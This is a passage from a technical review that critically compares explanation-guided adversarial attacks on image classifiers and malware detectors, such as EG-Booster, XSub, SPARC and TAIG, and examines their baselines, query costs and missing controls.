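This may not contradict the case for recomputed rankings that led to JSMA, because each refresh sends the attack back to the top of the list, so it may keep returning to the same pixels and never reach the others. A fixed ranking that also restarts after the top 10% of pixels, or about 100, is a better comparison. It succeeded on 50.3% of images in the white-box setting and 29.9% in the black-box setting. So when the attack handles only about 100 pixels at a time, a fresh ranking is much better than an old one if it comes from the target's own gradient, and somewhat better if it comes from a surrogate. Part of this gain may come from reaching new pixels, since the fixed version never goes beyond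 its first 100.

### Attacking the relevance map itself

An attack can also use relevance without ranking features by it. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) attacks a classifier that works in two stages. One network puts a photo in one of eight broad categories, such as bird or vehicle, and then a second network for that category picks the exact class. A coarse attack tries to change the category, while a fine attack tries to change the exact class but keep the category the same.

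At every step, the attack uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute two maps of the altered image, one for the current label and one for the runner-up. If P is the total positive relevance in a map and N the total size of its negative relevance, the attack minimises

P(current) − P(runner-up) − N(current) + N(runner-up)

by gradient descent on the image, with an ℓ∞ limit ε. Every pixel may change, and the maps are new at each step, so this isn't a fixed ranking, or an explanation-guided attack in the strict sense. The attribution serves as the loss.

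With the formulas as published, the loss would be zero for every image and class, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The formulas start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output and use rules that preserve the total and never produce negative values, so P would always be 1 and N would always be 0. The attack did change labels in the experiments, so the implementation presumably departs from the formulas.

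The comparison used a VGG-16 network, 1,000 ImageNet photos, and versions of DeepFool and PGD that Heidarizadeh and colleagues adapted to the two stages. The ℓ2 columns give the ℓ2 norm of the change as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm, and ε is on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Coarse success | Coarse ℓ2 | Fine success | Fine ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ε = 10 | 87.1% | 2.9% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
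| Relevance, ε = 20 | 92.5% | 3.2% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Relevance, ε = 40 | 99.3% | 4.1% | 100% | 1.5% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 100% | 2.6% | 95.7% | 0.8% |

DeepFool succeeded on every image at both levels with much smaller changes. The relevance attack beat PGD only at the fine level, where its largest single change was about seven times PGD's, even when PGD used ε = 10.

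Heidarizadeh and colleagues argue that their attack is easier to explain, but do not claim better success rates or smaller changes. In their example, a photo's classification changes from "vehicle" to "clothes" as relevance moves from the car to the person inside it. But the loss rewards such shifts in the relevance maps, so we would expect the maps to change whether or not they describe how the network reached its new answer.

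## Whether attacks change the pixels that explanations name, and correcting attacks with explanations

An attribution ranking would be an obvious guide for an attacker if attacks that ignore attributions changed the top-ranked pixels anyway. Some researchers assume that they do. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a saliency method, argues that gradient attacks and saliency maps share an objective, so the effect of changing a pixel should match the pixel's importance. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses an attack to pick out the features that an explanation should show. Experiments give this assumption limited support, and one group has tried to improve attacks by using the mismatch between the pixels that attacks change and the pixels that explanations rank highly.

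### Where an attack does its work

A gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget changes nearly every pixel, so it always changes the important ones. A more useful question is which changes the attack depends on. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides each image into an 8×8 grid and runs targeted attacks that can change only some of the squares. It scores each square by its Shapley value for reducing the perturbation size the attack needs.

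The squares with high scores were mostly those with the largest changes in the ℓ2 attack, but usually not in the ℓ∞ attack. In one photo of a girl, the ℓ∞ changes covered the whole image evenly, while the scores were concentrated on her face. Yet the two attacks depended on similar parts of the image. Their square scores overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76, on a measure that equals 1 for identical maps, while the sizes of their changes overlapped by only 0.47 to 0.67. Each average covers just ten images, but the linear analysis predicts this pattern, because only the ℓ2 attack scales its changes with the gradient.

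The parts of an image that an attack depends on may still differ from those that explain the original prediction. *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (2021) found that the regions important for classifying the original image usually differed from those that pushed the altered image toward the target class. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) found that attacks mainly distorted the saliency and activation maps for the wrong class and barely changed those for the true class.

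An attack can succeed by raising a rival class's score as well as by lowering the correct class's score. Wang and colleagues split ℓ2 perturbations into groups of strongly interacting neighbouring pixels and checked which effect was larger in each group. Between 32% and 63% of the groups mainly lowered the correct class's score in ordinary networks, compared with 48% to 83% in adversarially trained ones. An attribution computed only for the correct class therefore misses much of what a targeted attack exploits, especially on ordinary networks.

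### Explanation-Guided Diagnosis

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, examined attacks one feature at a time. They attacked an input, computed attributions for the altered version, and looked at the features that the attack had changed. They call a change negative if the feature now counts in favour of the true class. They also give each adversarial sample a precision score, which is the average of two numbers:

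- the share of changed features that count against the true class;
- the share that count in favour of a wrong class, averaged over all the wrong classes.

A sample is called "highly correlated" with its changes if this score, which isn't a correlation coefficient, is above 0.5. On average across eight models, 45% of the adversarial samples were only weakly correlated with their changes, and 36% of the changes were negative.

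Seven of the eight models detect malware, and one classifies images. The malware models use two datasets. CuckooTrace describes Windows programs by 1,549 behaviours, each present or absent, and EMBER describes them by 2,351 file properties. The table averages the results within each dataset.

| Dataset | Models | Weakly correlated samples | Negative changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | 5 | 58.8% | 45.0% |
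| EMBER | 2 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| MNIST | 1 | 55.7% | 49.4% |

The overall averages don't describe any of the three datasets well. We can't learn anything about gradient attacks from the MNIST result, because that attack only added random noise to the background and left the white pixels of the digit unchanged. We would expect random noise to push a pixel in the wrong direction about half the time, which is close to the 49.4% measured. The malware attacks changed features step by step until the detector labelled the program benign, also without following gradients.

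The precision score is also stricter for digits than for malware. Suppose a share p of the changed pixels count against the true digit and in favour of the new label, but not in favour of any of the other eight wrong digits, and the remaining changes do neither. The score is then (p + p/9)/2, which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above 90%. An attack in which 85% of the changes did what the attacker wanted would therefore count as weakly correlated. With two classes, as in malware detection, the same attack would score 0.85.

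Amich and Eshete then explained the clean input and changed only the features with a positive weight for the true class. This lowered the average accuracy after the attack from 14.1% to 0.3% on CuckooTrace and from 34.1% to 19.4% on EMBER. Choosing pixels by sign also helped on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 33.1% to 24.7%, but 43.4% of the changes were still negative. The explanation showed which pixels to change, but not whether to increase or decrease their values. A CuckooTrace feature can change only from absent to present, so choosing the feature also determines its new value.

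### Locating a perturbation from an explanation

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) ran the test in reverse, explaining the wrong prediction and checking whether the explanation pointed to the altered pixels. They confined each attack to one region of a photo. From 112 photos, they made 608 adversarial examples that the Inception v3 network classified as a wolf spider. They compared LIME, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, a version of saliency that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

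All three methods recovered the attacked region clearly better than a random choice of pixels. LIME did best, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3, followed by guided backpropagation at 2.06 and saliency at 2.58. Saliency came last even though it uses the same kind of information as the attack.

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues set a harder test in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022). They ran PGD on whole ImageNet photos, divided each photo into about 11 segments, and ranked the segments by their importance to the wrong prediction. They then added the perturbation to only the top three segments of the clean photo and counted how often the label changed.

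| Network | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

On the three newer networks, the top three segments were usually not enough to change the label. As a baseline, Hoedt and colleagues chose the segments where the perturbation was largest. The explanation methods did about as well as this baseline on photos, and some did slightly better. In a similar test on a network that detects singing in audio recordings, LIME did worse than the baseline for almost any number of segments. LIME's top three segments changed the label in 32% of the recordings that the network had first classified as singing and 41% of the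 others.

The baseline was probably much weaker on photos than on audio, so matching it on photos is a modest achievement. The audio attack penalised the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which favours putting large changes where they have the most effect. The PGD attack on photos took sign steps within an ℓ∞ limit, and Wang and colleagues found that the size of such changes is a poor guide to where they matter.

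In a second experiment, Hoedt and colleagues altered only one, three or five segments, kept the cases where this changed the label, and checked whether the explanation picked out the same segments. With one altered segment, LIME identified it in fewer than half of the audio cases, and the methods tested on photos missed it most of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a method can do much better than chance and still miss the altered segment in most cases.

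An explanation that misses the altered pixels isn't necessarily wrong. Göpfert and colleagues point out that pixels outside the attacked region can also contribute to the new label. Most attributions measure everything that supports the wrong class, not only what the attack changed. Integrated gradients with the clean image as its baseline would give every unchanged pixel a score of zero, but someone who has only the altered image can't compute it.

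Many explanations also look much the same before and after an attack. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked a VGG16 network with FGSM, its iterated version, and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. For every saliency method except their own, the map for the predicted class looked the same on the clean and attacked images, even though the attack had changed the predicted class.

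Gu and Tresp's method computes guided backpropagation maps for two classes, scales each colour channel to the same total, subtracts one map from the other and keeps the positive part. When an attack changed the predicted class from vulture to kite, the highlighted area moved from the bird's head to its wings. They explain that the subtraction shows why one class scores higher than another, while an ordinary map shows only why a single class gets its score.

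Maps that look alike can still rank the pixels differently. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) compared LIME's top eight regions before and after an attack. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.413 when the attack succeeded and 0.442 when it failed. If all the regions were the same size, this would mean about 4.7 and 4.9 shared regions out of eight. The explanations changed a good deal, but almost as much when the attack failed, and some of the change may come from LIME's random sampling.

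### EG-Booster

The second 2021 paper by the same pair turns the case study into a general tool. EG-Booster, which Amich and Eshete introduced in *EG-Booster* (2021), takes the output of any untargeted attack and revises it:

1. Compute SHAP scores for the correct class on the clean image.
2. Restore the original value of each feature with a negative score. If the first attack had succeeded and this restores the correct label, put the change back.
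3. If the classifier is still right, go through the features with positive scores and add a random change to each. If a change exceeds the budget, shrink it, and drop it if it still doesn't fit after a set number of tries.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes.

EG-Booster uses only the signs of the scores, so it doesn't rank features. The scores stay fixed and restrict added changes to features that currently support the correct class. If the original attack succeeded, EG-Booster tests each removal, but it keeps added changes without checking whether they lowered the margin. As in the MNIST case study, the explanation doesn't determine the direction of the change.

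Amich and Eshete describe SHAP as having no access to the target model, which would make EG-Booster usable in a black-box attack. But Deep Explainer, the version they single out for images, is one of the faster variants that need access to the network's internals, so a black-box attacker couldn't use it.

EG-Booster was combined with seven attacks, though each model was tested against only some of them. BIM is the iterated version of FGSM, and MIM adds momentum to BIM. HSJA needs only the predicted label, and SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The table shows the evasion rate (the share of test images misclassified) before and after applying EG-Booster.

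| Attack | MNIST, undefended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 28.20% → 89.71% | 83.04% → 87.45% | 73.27% → 74.73% |
| FGSM, ℓ2 | – | 22.36% → 30.14% | 9.75% → 18.05% |
| BIM, ℓ∞ | 49.92% → 89.08% | – | – |
| MIM, ℓ∞ | 41.34% → 79.08% | – | – |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 55.09% → 88.69% | 91.07% → 92.34% | 86.25% → 86.76% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.80% → 99.89% | 22.46% → 31.12% | 9.66% → 18.37% |
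| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 99.14% → 99.72% | 99.22% → 99.22% | 99.00% → 99.75% |
| HSJA, ℓ∞ | – | 14.04% → 28.87% | – |
| SPSA, ℓ∞ | – | – | 10.80% → 23.46% |

Amich and Eshete report average gains of 28.78, 6.23 and 5.41 percentage points for the three models, though the rows of the table give 28.78, 6.16 and 5.40. EG-Booster reduced the number of changed features by 36% to 52% on the two CIFAR-10 models. On MNIST, the number rose by about 14% for FGSM and BIM and fell by 4% to 15% for the other attacks.

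The revision took an average of 0.55 seconds per image on MNIST, 27 seconds on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds on the defended one. At 82 seconds per image, revising one attack on 5,000 images takes more than four and a half days.

SHAP scores can vary between runs, so Amich and Eshete repeated EG-Booster on 1,000 images. The final predictions were almost identical across runs, while SHAP's top ten features varied more. They attribute the difference to EG-Booster's use of the scores' signs, which vary less than their sizes. They may be right, but comparing the stability of predicted labels with that of feature lists doesn't establish it. In the CIFAR-10 tests with PGD, the original attack had already succeeded on most images, and EG-Booster preserves a success whatever the signs are.

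### Weak baselines and a missing control

EG-Booster can't have a lower evasion rate than the attack it starts from, because it reverses any removal that would undo a success. When the original attack fails, EG-Booster adds a second search. The gain in evasion rate would therefore be zero or more even if the attribution signs were random, so a positive average gain alone doesn't show that the explanations helped.

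A control should run the same procedure with randomly assigned signs, keeping the number of positive features and the number of queries the same. Amich and Eshete don't report such a control, or one that gives the original attack the same extra time. The reduction in changed features needs a control too. On an image where the attack has succeeded, EG-Booster undoes the changes one at a time and keeps every removal that leaves the label wrong. Doing this with a random half of the features might allow nearly as many removals.

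The gains were much larger for attacks that were weak to begin with. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on at least 99% of images on every model and gained less than one percentage point. The large gains on MNIST came from ℓ∞ attacks that had performed surprisingly badly. FGSM with ε = 0.3 reached only 28.20%, while Goodfellow and colleagues had reached 89.4% on a different network with a smaller perturbation budget.

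The two PGD results on MNIST are even stranger. Both attacks supposedly had a budget of 0.3, but the ℓ2 attack succeeded 99.80% of the time and the ℓ∞ attack only 55.09%, or 88.69% with EG-Booster. A well-run ℓ∞ attack should succeed at least as often as the ℓ2 attack, because any change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.3 has no single entry larger than 0.3 and so also satisfies the ℓ∞ limit. Either the ℓ∞ attack was badly run or the budgets were not really equal. The listed PGD settings include a step size of 0.5, larger than the whole budget, which may be part of the problem.

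The CIFAR-10 baselines also look weak. PGD failed on 9% of images on the undefended network, even with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. In the GreedyPixel tests, APGD succeeded on every image with a far smaller budget, though on a different undefended network.

The evasion rates also seem to include images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 86.41% of clean test images correctly, so an attack could cause new errors on at most that share of the images, yet PGD's evasion rate is 91.07%. If clean errors do count, HSJA's 14.04% is only 0.45 points above the network's clean error rate of 13.59%, and EG-Booster's largest gain on this network, 14.83 points, came from improving an attack that had barely worked.

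These results show that EG-Booster can find adversarial examples that a poorly performing attack misses, but not that explanations improve a strong attack. Amich and Eshete did not test AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had published the year before.

### When a negative score is a reason to skip a feature

In the four-pixel example, changing either of the pixels with negative contributions was enough to flip the label. This weakens the argument for step 2, which is that the attacker can ignore features with negative scores because they already count against the correct class.

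How much skipping features with negative scores weakens an attack depends on whether those features can still change in the direction that helps the attacker. Suppose the margin is linear, the baseline value bᵢ lies strictly between black and white, and pixel i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). A black pixel with a negative contribution must have a positive weight, so the attacker would need to darken it, but it is already as dark as possible. A white pixel with a negative contribution must have a negative weight, so the attacker would need to brighten it, which is also impossible. Skipping negative scores therefore doesn't weaken the attack on an image made up only of black and white pixels.

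MNIST images and the present-or-absent features of CuckooTrace are close to this case. This may partly explain why selecting features by sign worked better on those datasets than on CIFAR-10, though the weak MNIST attacks make it hard to tell. In a colour photo, most values lie in the middle of the range. If a value is 0.6, its baseline is 0.5 and its weight is negative, its contribution is negative, but the attacker can still lower the margin by raising the value.

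The rule can even leave a nearly successful attack further from success. Suppose an image has 1,000 features whose gradients all have size 1, the margin is 20 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.03. Suppose also that half the features have negative scores but room to move in the harmful direction. A weak attack that moves every feature by 0.019 in its harmful direction lowers the margin to 1. EG-Booster then undoes half of these changes, which raises the margin to 10.5. Moving the other 500 features to the limit in their harmful directions would lower the margin only to 5, whereas moving all 1,000 to the limit would have lowered it to −10.

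Amich and Eshete argue that undoing changes leaves more of the budget for useful ones. This is true under an ℓ2 budget, which all the features share, but not under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each feature separately. Ten of the 18 attack-model combinations they tested used an ℓ∞ budget.

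## Explanation-guided attacks without access to gradients

A black-box attacker can only learn about a pixel by changing it and querying the model, whereas a white-box attacker can rank every pixel with one backward pass. Because the model's owner may charge for queries or notice an unusual number of them, a good ranking of which pixels to change first could help a black-box attacker more.

Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are worth changing, and changing any ten of them flips the label. An attacker who tests pixels in random order needs to test about 200 to find ten. At eight queries per pixel, as in GreedyPixel, that takes about 1,600 queries, while an attacker with a perfect ranking would need 80. The ranking is therefore worthwhile only if producing it takes fewer than about 1,500 queries.

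An attacker can get the ranking from explanations that the model's owner returns with its predictions, estimate it by querying the model, or compute it from an attribution on a substitute model.

### When the owner returns explanations

Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, describe an attack on services that explain their predictions. For any image, the attacker receives the predicted class and SHAP scores, which it sums over the colour channels to get one score per pixel. The attack then has three steps:

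1. Choose another class at random, request explanations for several images of that class, and keep the image whose top pixel has the highest score. Vu and colleagues call this image the golden sample.
2. Request the prediction and explanation for the image under attack.
3. Replace its K highest-ranked pixels with the K highest-ranked pixels of the golden sample, matching them by rank.

The attacker changes only K pixels, chosen using a fixed ranking, and doesn't check any change against the model, so the number of queries doesn't depend on K or the image size. The attacker can also prepare golden samples in advance and reuse them, so a new image needs only one prediction and one explanation.

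This count excludes the work of computing the explanation, which the owner does. Like Amich and Eshete, Vu and colleagues use Deep Explainer, which needs access to the network's internals. An attacker who had to estimate Shapley values by querying the model would need thousands of queries per image. The attack also requires the owner to return numerical scores for individual pixels on any image the attacker submits.

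Two constants, α and β, control the strength of the substitution:

x′ = x − α · (top K pixels of x) + β · (top K pixels of the golden sample)

Setting α = β = 1 is meant to give a plain swap. On CIFAR-10, swapping one pixel succeeded on 10.30% of images. Raising α to 100 increased the success rate to 79.62%, and changing 90 pixels with α = 1 and β = 3 gave a rate of 96.01%.

The plain swap succeeded about as often as the one-pixel white-box attacks by Dong and colleagues, which worked on 12.4% and 15.2% of images on a different network. The jump to 79.62% probably comes from invalid pixel values. With α = 100, a pixel with a value of 0.5 becomes about −49, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Vu and colleagues don't describe any step that brings such values back into range, and without one the results are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

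The only other attack in the comparison is EG-Booster, at 28.87%. Vu and colleagues took this figure from Amich and Eshete, who had obtained it by improving a weak ℓ∞ attack on a different network. Vu and colleagues ran no other black-box attack on their own network and did not try swapping randomly chosen pixels, so the results don't show that the explanations helped. They also say they attacked only correctly classified images, 9,806 of them from CIFAR-10, but a network with 82% accuracy would classify only about 8,200 of the 10,000 test images correctly.

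### What an explanation gives away

XSub uses only the order of the scores, but some explanations reveal much more. If a service publishes signed gradient times input, an attacker can divide each score by the pixel's value and recover the exact gradient for every pixel that isn't black. The attacker could then run something very close to PGD by requesting a new explanation after each step. With integrated gradients, dividing each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline gives only the average gradient along the path, which is still a useful direction for an attack.

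Model owners can try to hide the feature ranking. Vu and colleagues describe XRand, a defence that does this with local differential privacy, a method of randising released data. They note that such defences were developed mainly for structured data, like malware features. Neighbouring pixels in an image are highly correlated, so an attacker may be able to infer a hidden pixel's importance from the pixels around it.

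### Paying for the ranking with queries

An attacker who receives no explanations can estimate importance by hiding parts of the image and watching the model's confidence. Doing this for single pixels takes too many queries, so Ho, Nguyen and Le, in *SPARC*, presented at the ESANN conference in 2026, rank regions instead. Their untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour, with an algorithm called QuickShift.
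2. Query the model with copies of the image in which random sets of superpixels are blacked out.
3. Score each superpixel by the model's average confidence in the original class over the copies that keep it visible.
4. Change the superpixels in descending order of score, in groups of 5% of the total or at least two, until the label flips. Each superpixel gets a uniform shift, and those with higher scores get a larger share of an ℓ1 budget of 20.
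5. If this fails, apply stronger changes to the top 5% of superpixels, within an ℓ2 budget of 20.

Ho and colleagues argue that attacking superpixels in order of importance reduces the number of queries from O(K) to O(m*), where K is the number of superpixels and m* is the number that the attack must change. This count excludes the queries needed to rank the superpixels. Hiding each superpixel once to measure its importance would take K queries, so the total would still be O(K). Random masks can take fewer queries, but only if the attacker uses fewer masks than there are superpixels and accepts a noisier ranking.

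Ho and colleagues tested SPARC on 1,000 ImageNet photos with an Inception v3 network and compared it with five attacks that don't use superpixels. The measured query totals include the queries spent on the ranking.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | ℓ2 | Targeted success | Queries | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 96.5% | 997 | 3.96 | 63.4% | 5,075 | 8.42 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.96 | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.42 |
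| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.62 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.93 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.0 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |

SPARC uses just 72 queries, but the order in which it changes superpixels can account for only a small part of the saving. The attack changes at least 5% of the superpixels at a time, so it gets through all of them in about 20 groups. If each group takes one query, even the worst order would finish this phase in about 20 queries. Computing the ranking may well have taken more queries than that. The ranking could still help in other ways, since the attack also uses it to divide the budget and to choose where to apply the stronger changes.

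The attack uses an average of only 72 queries in total, so the ranking must be rough. If the attacker uses 60 masks that each keep half of the superpixels, each score is an average of about 30 confidence values, with a standard error of about 18% of their standard deviation. Ho and colleagues' formula adds more noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a superpixel instead of the actual number. A superpixel that stays visible in 34 masks instead of 30 gets a score about 13% too high. Such a ranking can identify regions with a large effect, but it probably can't order the rest reliably. Ho and colleagues don't report the number of masks or a run with the superpixels in random order.

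The attacks also had different limits on how much they could change an image. SPARC's second phase allows an ℓ2 change of up to 20, while Square Attack's limit was probably 5.0, the average size of its untargeted changes. SPARC's average change was smaller than Square Attack's, but its higher limit may have helped it with the hardest images.

The targeted attack instead builds candidate changes from the differences between the original image and images of the target class. Its changes were less than a fifth the length of the untargeted attack's, even though any targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. The untargeted attack therefore seems to save queries partly by making larger changes than many images need.

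*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates gradient-based saliency maps from the model's outputs. Using these maps in transfer attacks raised success rates by 1.4% on average.

### A mask that knows nothing about the classifier

*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) restricts the search to a salient region, which comes from a salient-object detector rather than an attribution. The detector is a separate network that marks the objects that stand out in a photo. Dai and colleagues chose it because computing Grad-CAM on a substitute model would require some knowledge of the target's training data. The detector gives the same mask for every classifier, so the mask can help only if the classifier relies on the objects the detector finds.

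The attack ranks blocks of pixels by querying the classifier. It divides a 256×256 photo into blocks of 16×16 pixels and tries brightening and darkening the salient part of each block, as marked by the mask, by ε = 0.05. It sorts the blocks by their effect on the margin, splits the best one into smaller blocks and tries flipping the change in each, checking each change before keeping it. It continues down to single pixels if the margin keeps improving, then goes back to the next-best block.

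Dai and colleagues also added the mask to two existing attacks. They measured how visible a change was with a score called most apparent distortion, and treated the change as imperceptible if the score was 30 or less. The table gives results for 10,000 photos, an Inception v3 network and up to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success | Success with imperceptible change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
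| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Parsimonious with mask | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% |
| Square Attack with mask | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% |

The mask made both existing attacks less successful. With a limit of 3,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate fell by almost 11 percentage points. Dai and colleagues conclude that the mask makes attacks harder to see. This is true of the average distortion, but the share of imperceptible successes fell for the Parsimonious attack. Saliency Attack's much better results on visibility therefore come mostly from how it searches within the salient region.

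A test on 1,000 photos separates the two effects more directly:

| Version | Queries | Success | Success with imperceptible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% |
| Non-salient region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% |
| Salient region, simpler greedy search | 2,727 | 56.0% | 50.7% |

Restricting the search to the salient region used 24% fewer queries and lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. Part of the saving comes from testing fewer blocks. The whole photo has 256 blocks, so trying both directions takes 512 queries before the attack can sort them. A region covering 35% of the photo takes about 180, and this difference could account for more than half of the 605 queries saved. Location matters too, because the non-salient region is smaller than the whole image but took more queries and gave a lower success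 rate. Changing only the non-salient region still fooled the network on 78.2% of photos.

Wang, Yin and colleagues give a similar reason in *PISA* for using attention in a black-box attack: searching a whole high-resolution image runs into the curse of dimensionality, because the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of pixels.

### Attribution on a substitute model

With a substitute model, the attacker can compute any attribution without querying the target. The attacker can then use the attribution to order queries to the target, as GreedyPixel does, or build the whole adversarial example on the substitute and hope it transfers to the target. DI-AA's examples, built from a relevance ranking, transferred about as well as AutoAttack's.

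Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, use attribution without ranking anything. Their attack, TAIG, replaces the gradient in an iterated sign attack with the integrated gradients of the correct class's logit:

x′ = x − α · sign(IG(x))

Here α is the step size. Every pixel with a nonzero attribution changes by the same amount, so the sizes of the scores don't matter. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is never negative, so it can't change the sign of a score. TAIG therefore follows the sign of the average gradient over darkened copies of the image, except at black pixels, which have a score of zero and don't change.

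The basic version, TAIG-S, averages gradients along a straight path from a black image to the input image. TAIG-R adds random noise to the points on the path. On a ResNet-50, 68% of TAIG-S's signs matched those of the ordinary gradient, compared with 58% of TAIG-R's. Chance would give 50%.

Huang and Kong compared TAIG with three other ways of improving transfer. SI averages gradients over scaled copies of the image, VT smooths the gradient using nearby points, and LinBP skips some of the network's non-linear steps when computing gradients. All the attacks used ResNet-50 as the substitute and computed the same number of gradients, 1,500 for the smaller ℓ∞ budget and 3,000 for the larger. The table gives average success rates on five other networks.

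| Attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 26.0% | 56.0% |
| VT | 29.6% | 58.2% |
| LinBP | 45.4% | 85.1% |
| TAIG-S | 33.3% | 63.8% |
| TAIG-R | 53.7% | 88.2% |

TAIG-S, which uses the standard form of integrated gradients, did worse than LinBP. TAIG-R did better than all the others, although its signs agreed least with the gradient. Estimating the integral more accurately did not improve TAIG-S, whose average success rate was 33.5% with 20 points on the path and 33.3% with 70. TAIG-R's advantage seems to come from averaging over varied copies of the image, which makes the attack less specific to the substitute model, rather than from identifying more accurately which pixels matter.

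Both versions also improved other attacks. When Huang and Kong replaced the gradient in an attack that uses momentum and random resizing, average success at ε = 8/255 rose from 27.4% to 42.7% with TAIG-S and to 61.2% with TAIG-R. These versions used about 30 times as many gradients per step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation, although LinBP did no better with 1,500 gradients than with 300.

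Later work has moved further away from attribution. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao et al., 2024) started from MIG, a version of TAIG with momentum. Using several arbitrary baselines instead of a black image reduced average success from 50.8% to 13.6%, and success on the substitute from 100% to 18.6%. If a baseline pixel is brighter than the image pixel, xᵢ − bᵢ is negative, and multiplying the gradient by it reverses the gradient's sign. The result is still a legitimate attribution, but it sends the attack in the wrong direction.

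Ren and colleagues therefore require a path along which no pixel gets darker. This can't be strictly necessary, because TAIG-R's random path doesn't meet this requirement, yet it transfers better than TAIG-S's straight one. Their final attack, MuMoDIG, uses baselines that are never brighter than the image and adds randomly resized or distorted copies. With a ResNet-18 substitute and ε = 16/255, it succeeded 73.9% of the time on average against other networks and defences, compared with 67.2% for SIA, which transforms parts of the image without using attribution. With a Swin-T transformer as the substitute, however, GRA, which combines gradients from noisy copies, averaged 74.5% to MuMoDIG's 73.0%.

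The best version of MuMoDIG evaluates only one point on each path, so its "integrated gradient" is a single gradient at an altered copy of the image. Increasing the number of points from 1 to 50 raised success from 59.2% to 67.9%, while increasing the number of transformed copies by the same amount raised it to 82.8%. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, MuMoDIG succeeded on 92.5% of images against convolutional networks and 62.3% against transformers, compared with 73.2% and 39.5% for NAA, which uses attribution to weight the neurons inside the network. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, using transfer attacks to improve attributions.

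### Better order or fewer, larger regions?

The transfer attacks don't show how many queries a ranking saves, since they use neither rankings nor queries. The cleanest test of pixel order is still GreedyPixel's comparison with a random order, in which an order from a substitute model raised success on ImageNet by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The large gain came from using the target's own gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

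Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for GreedyPixel's fixed order, but it applies equally to a shuffled one. If an attacker picks pixels at random and may pick the same one twice, visiting all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 7,700 picks on average. Going through any fixed list of the pixels takes 1,024. Most of this saving comes from not repeating pixels, and a shuffled list avoids repeats as well as a ranked one.

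Testing larger regions saves many more queries. Dividing a 256×256 photo into 16×16 blocks reduces the number of places to test from 65,536 to 256, though changing all the pixels in a block in the same direction is less precise because their effects may partly cancel. Square Attack uses large regions without ranking their importance, and Dai and colleagues note that it can fool an ImageNet classifier with tens of queries on average. That figure is for an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, whereas the 1,100 queries in SPARC's comparison are for an ℓ2 limit. Under a suitable limit, an attack without a ranking might therefore need no more queries than SPARC's 72.

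Large regions also make the changes easier to see. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Square Attack changed nearly every pixel, while Saliency Attack changed 3.4% of pixels but needed far more queries. A ranking may be more useful for keeping changes small than for saving queries. However, Saliency Attack ranks blocks by measuring the effect of each one, rather than by using an explanation.

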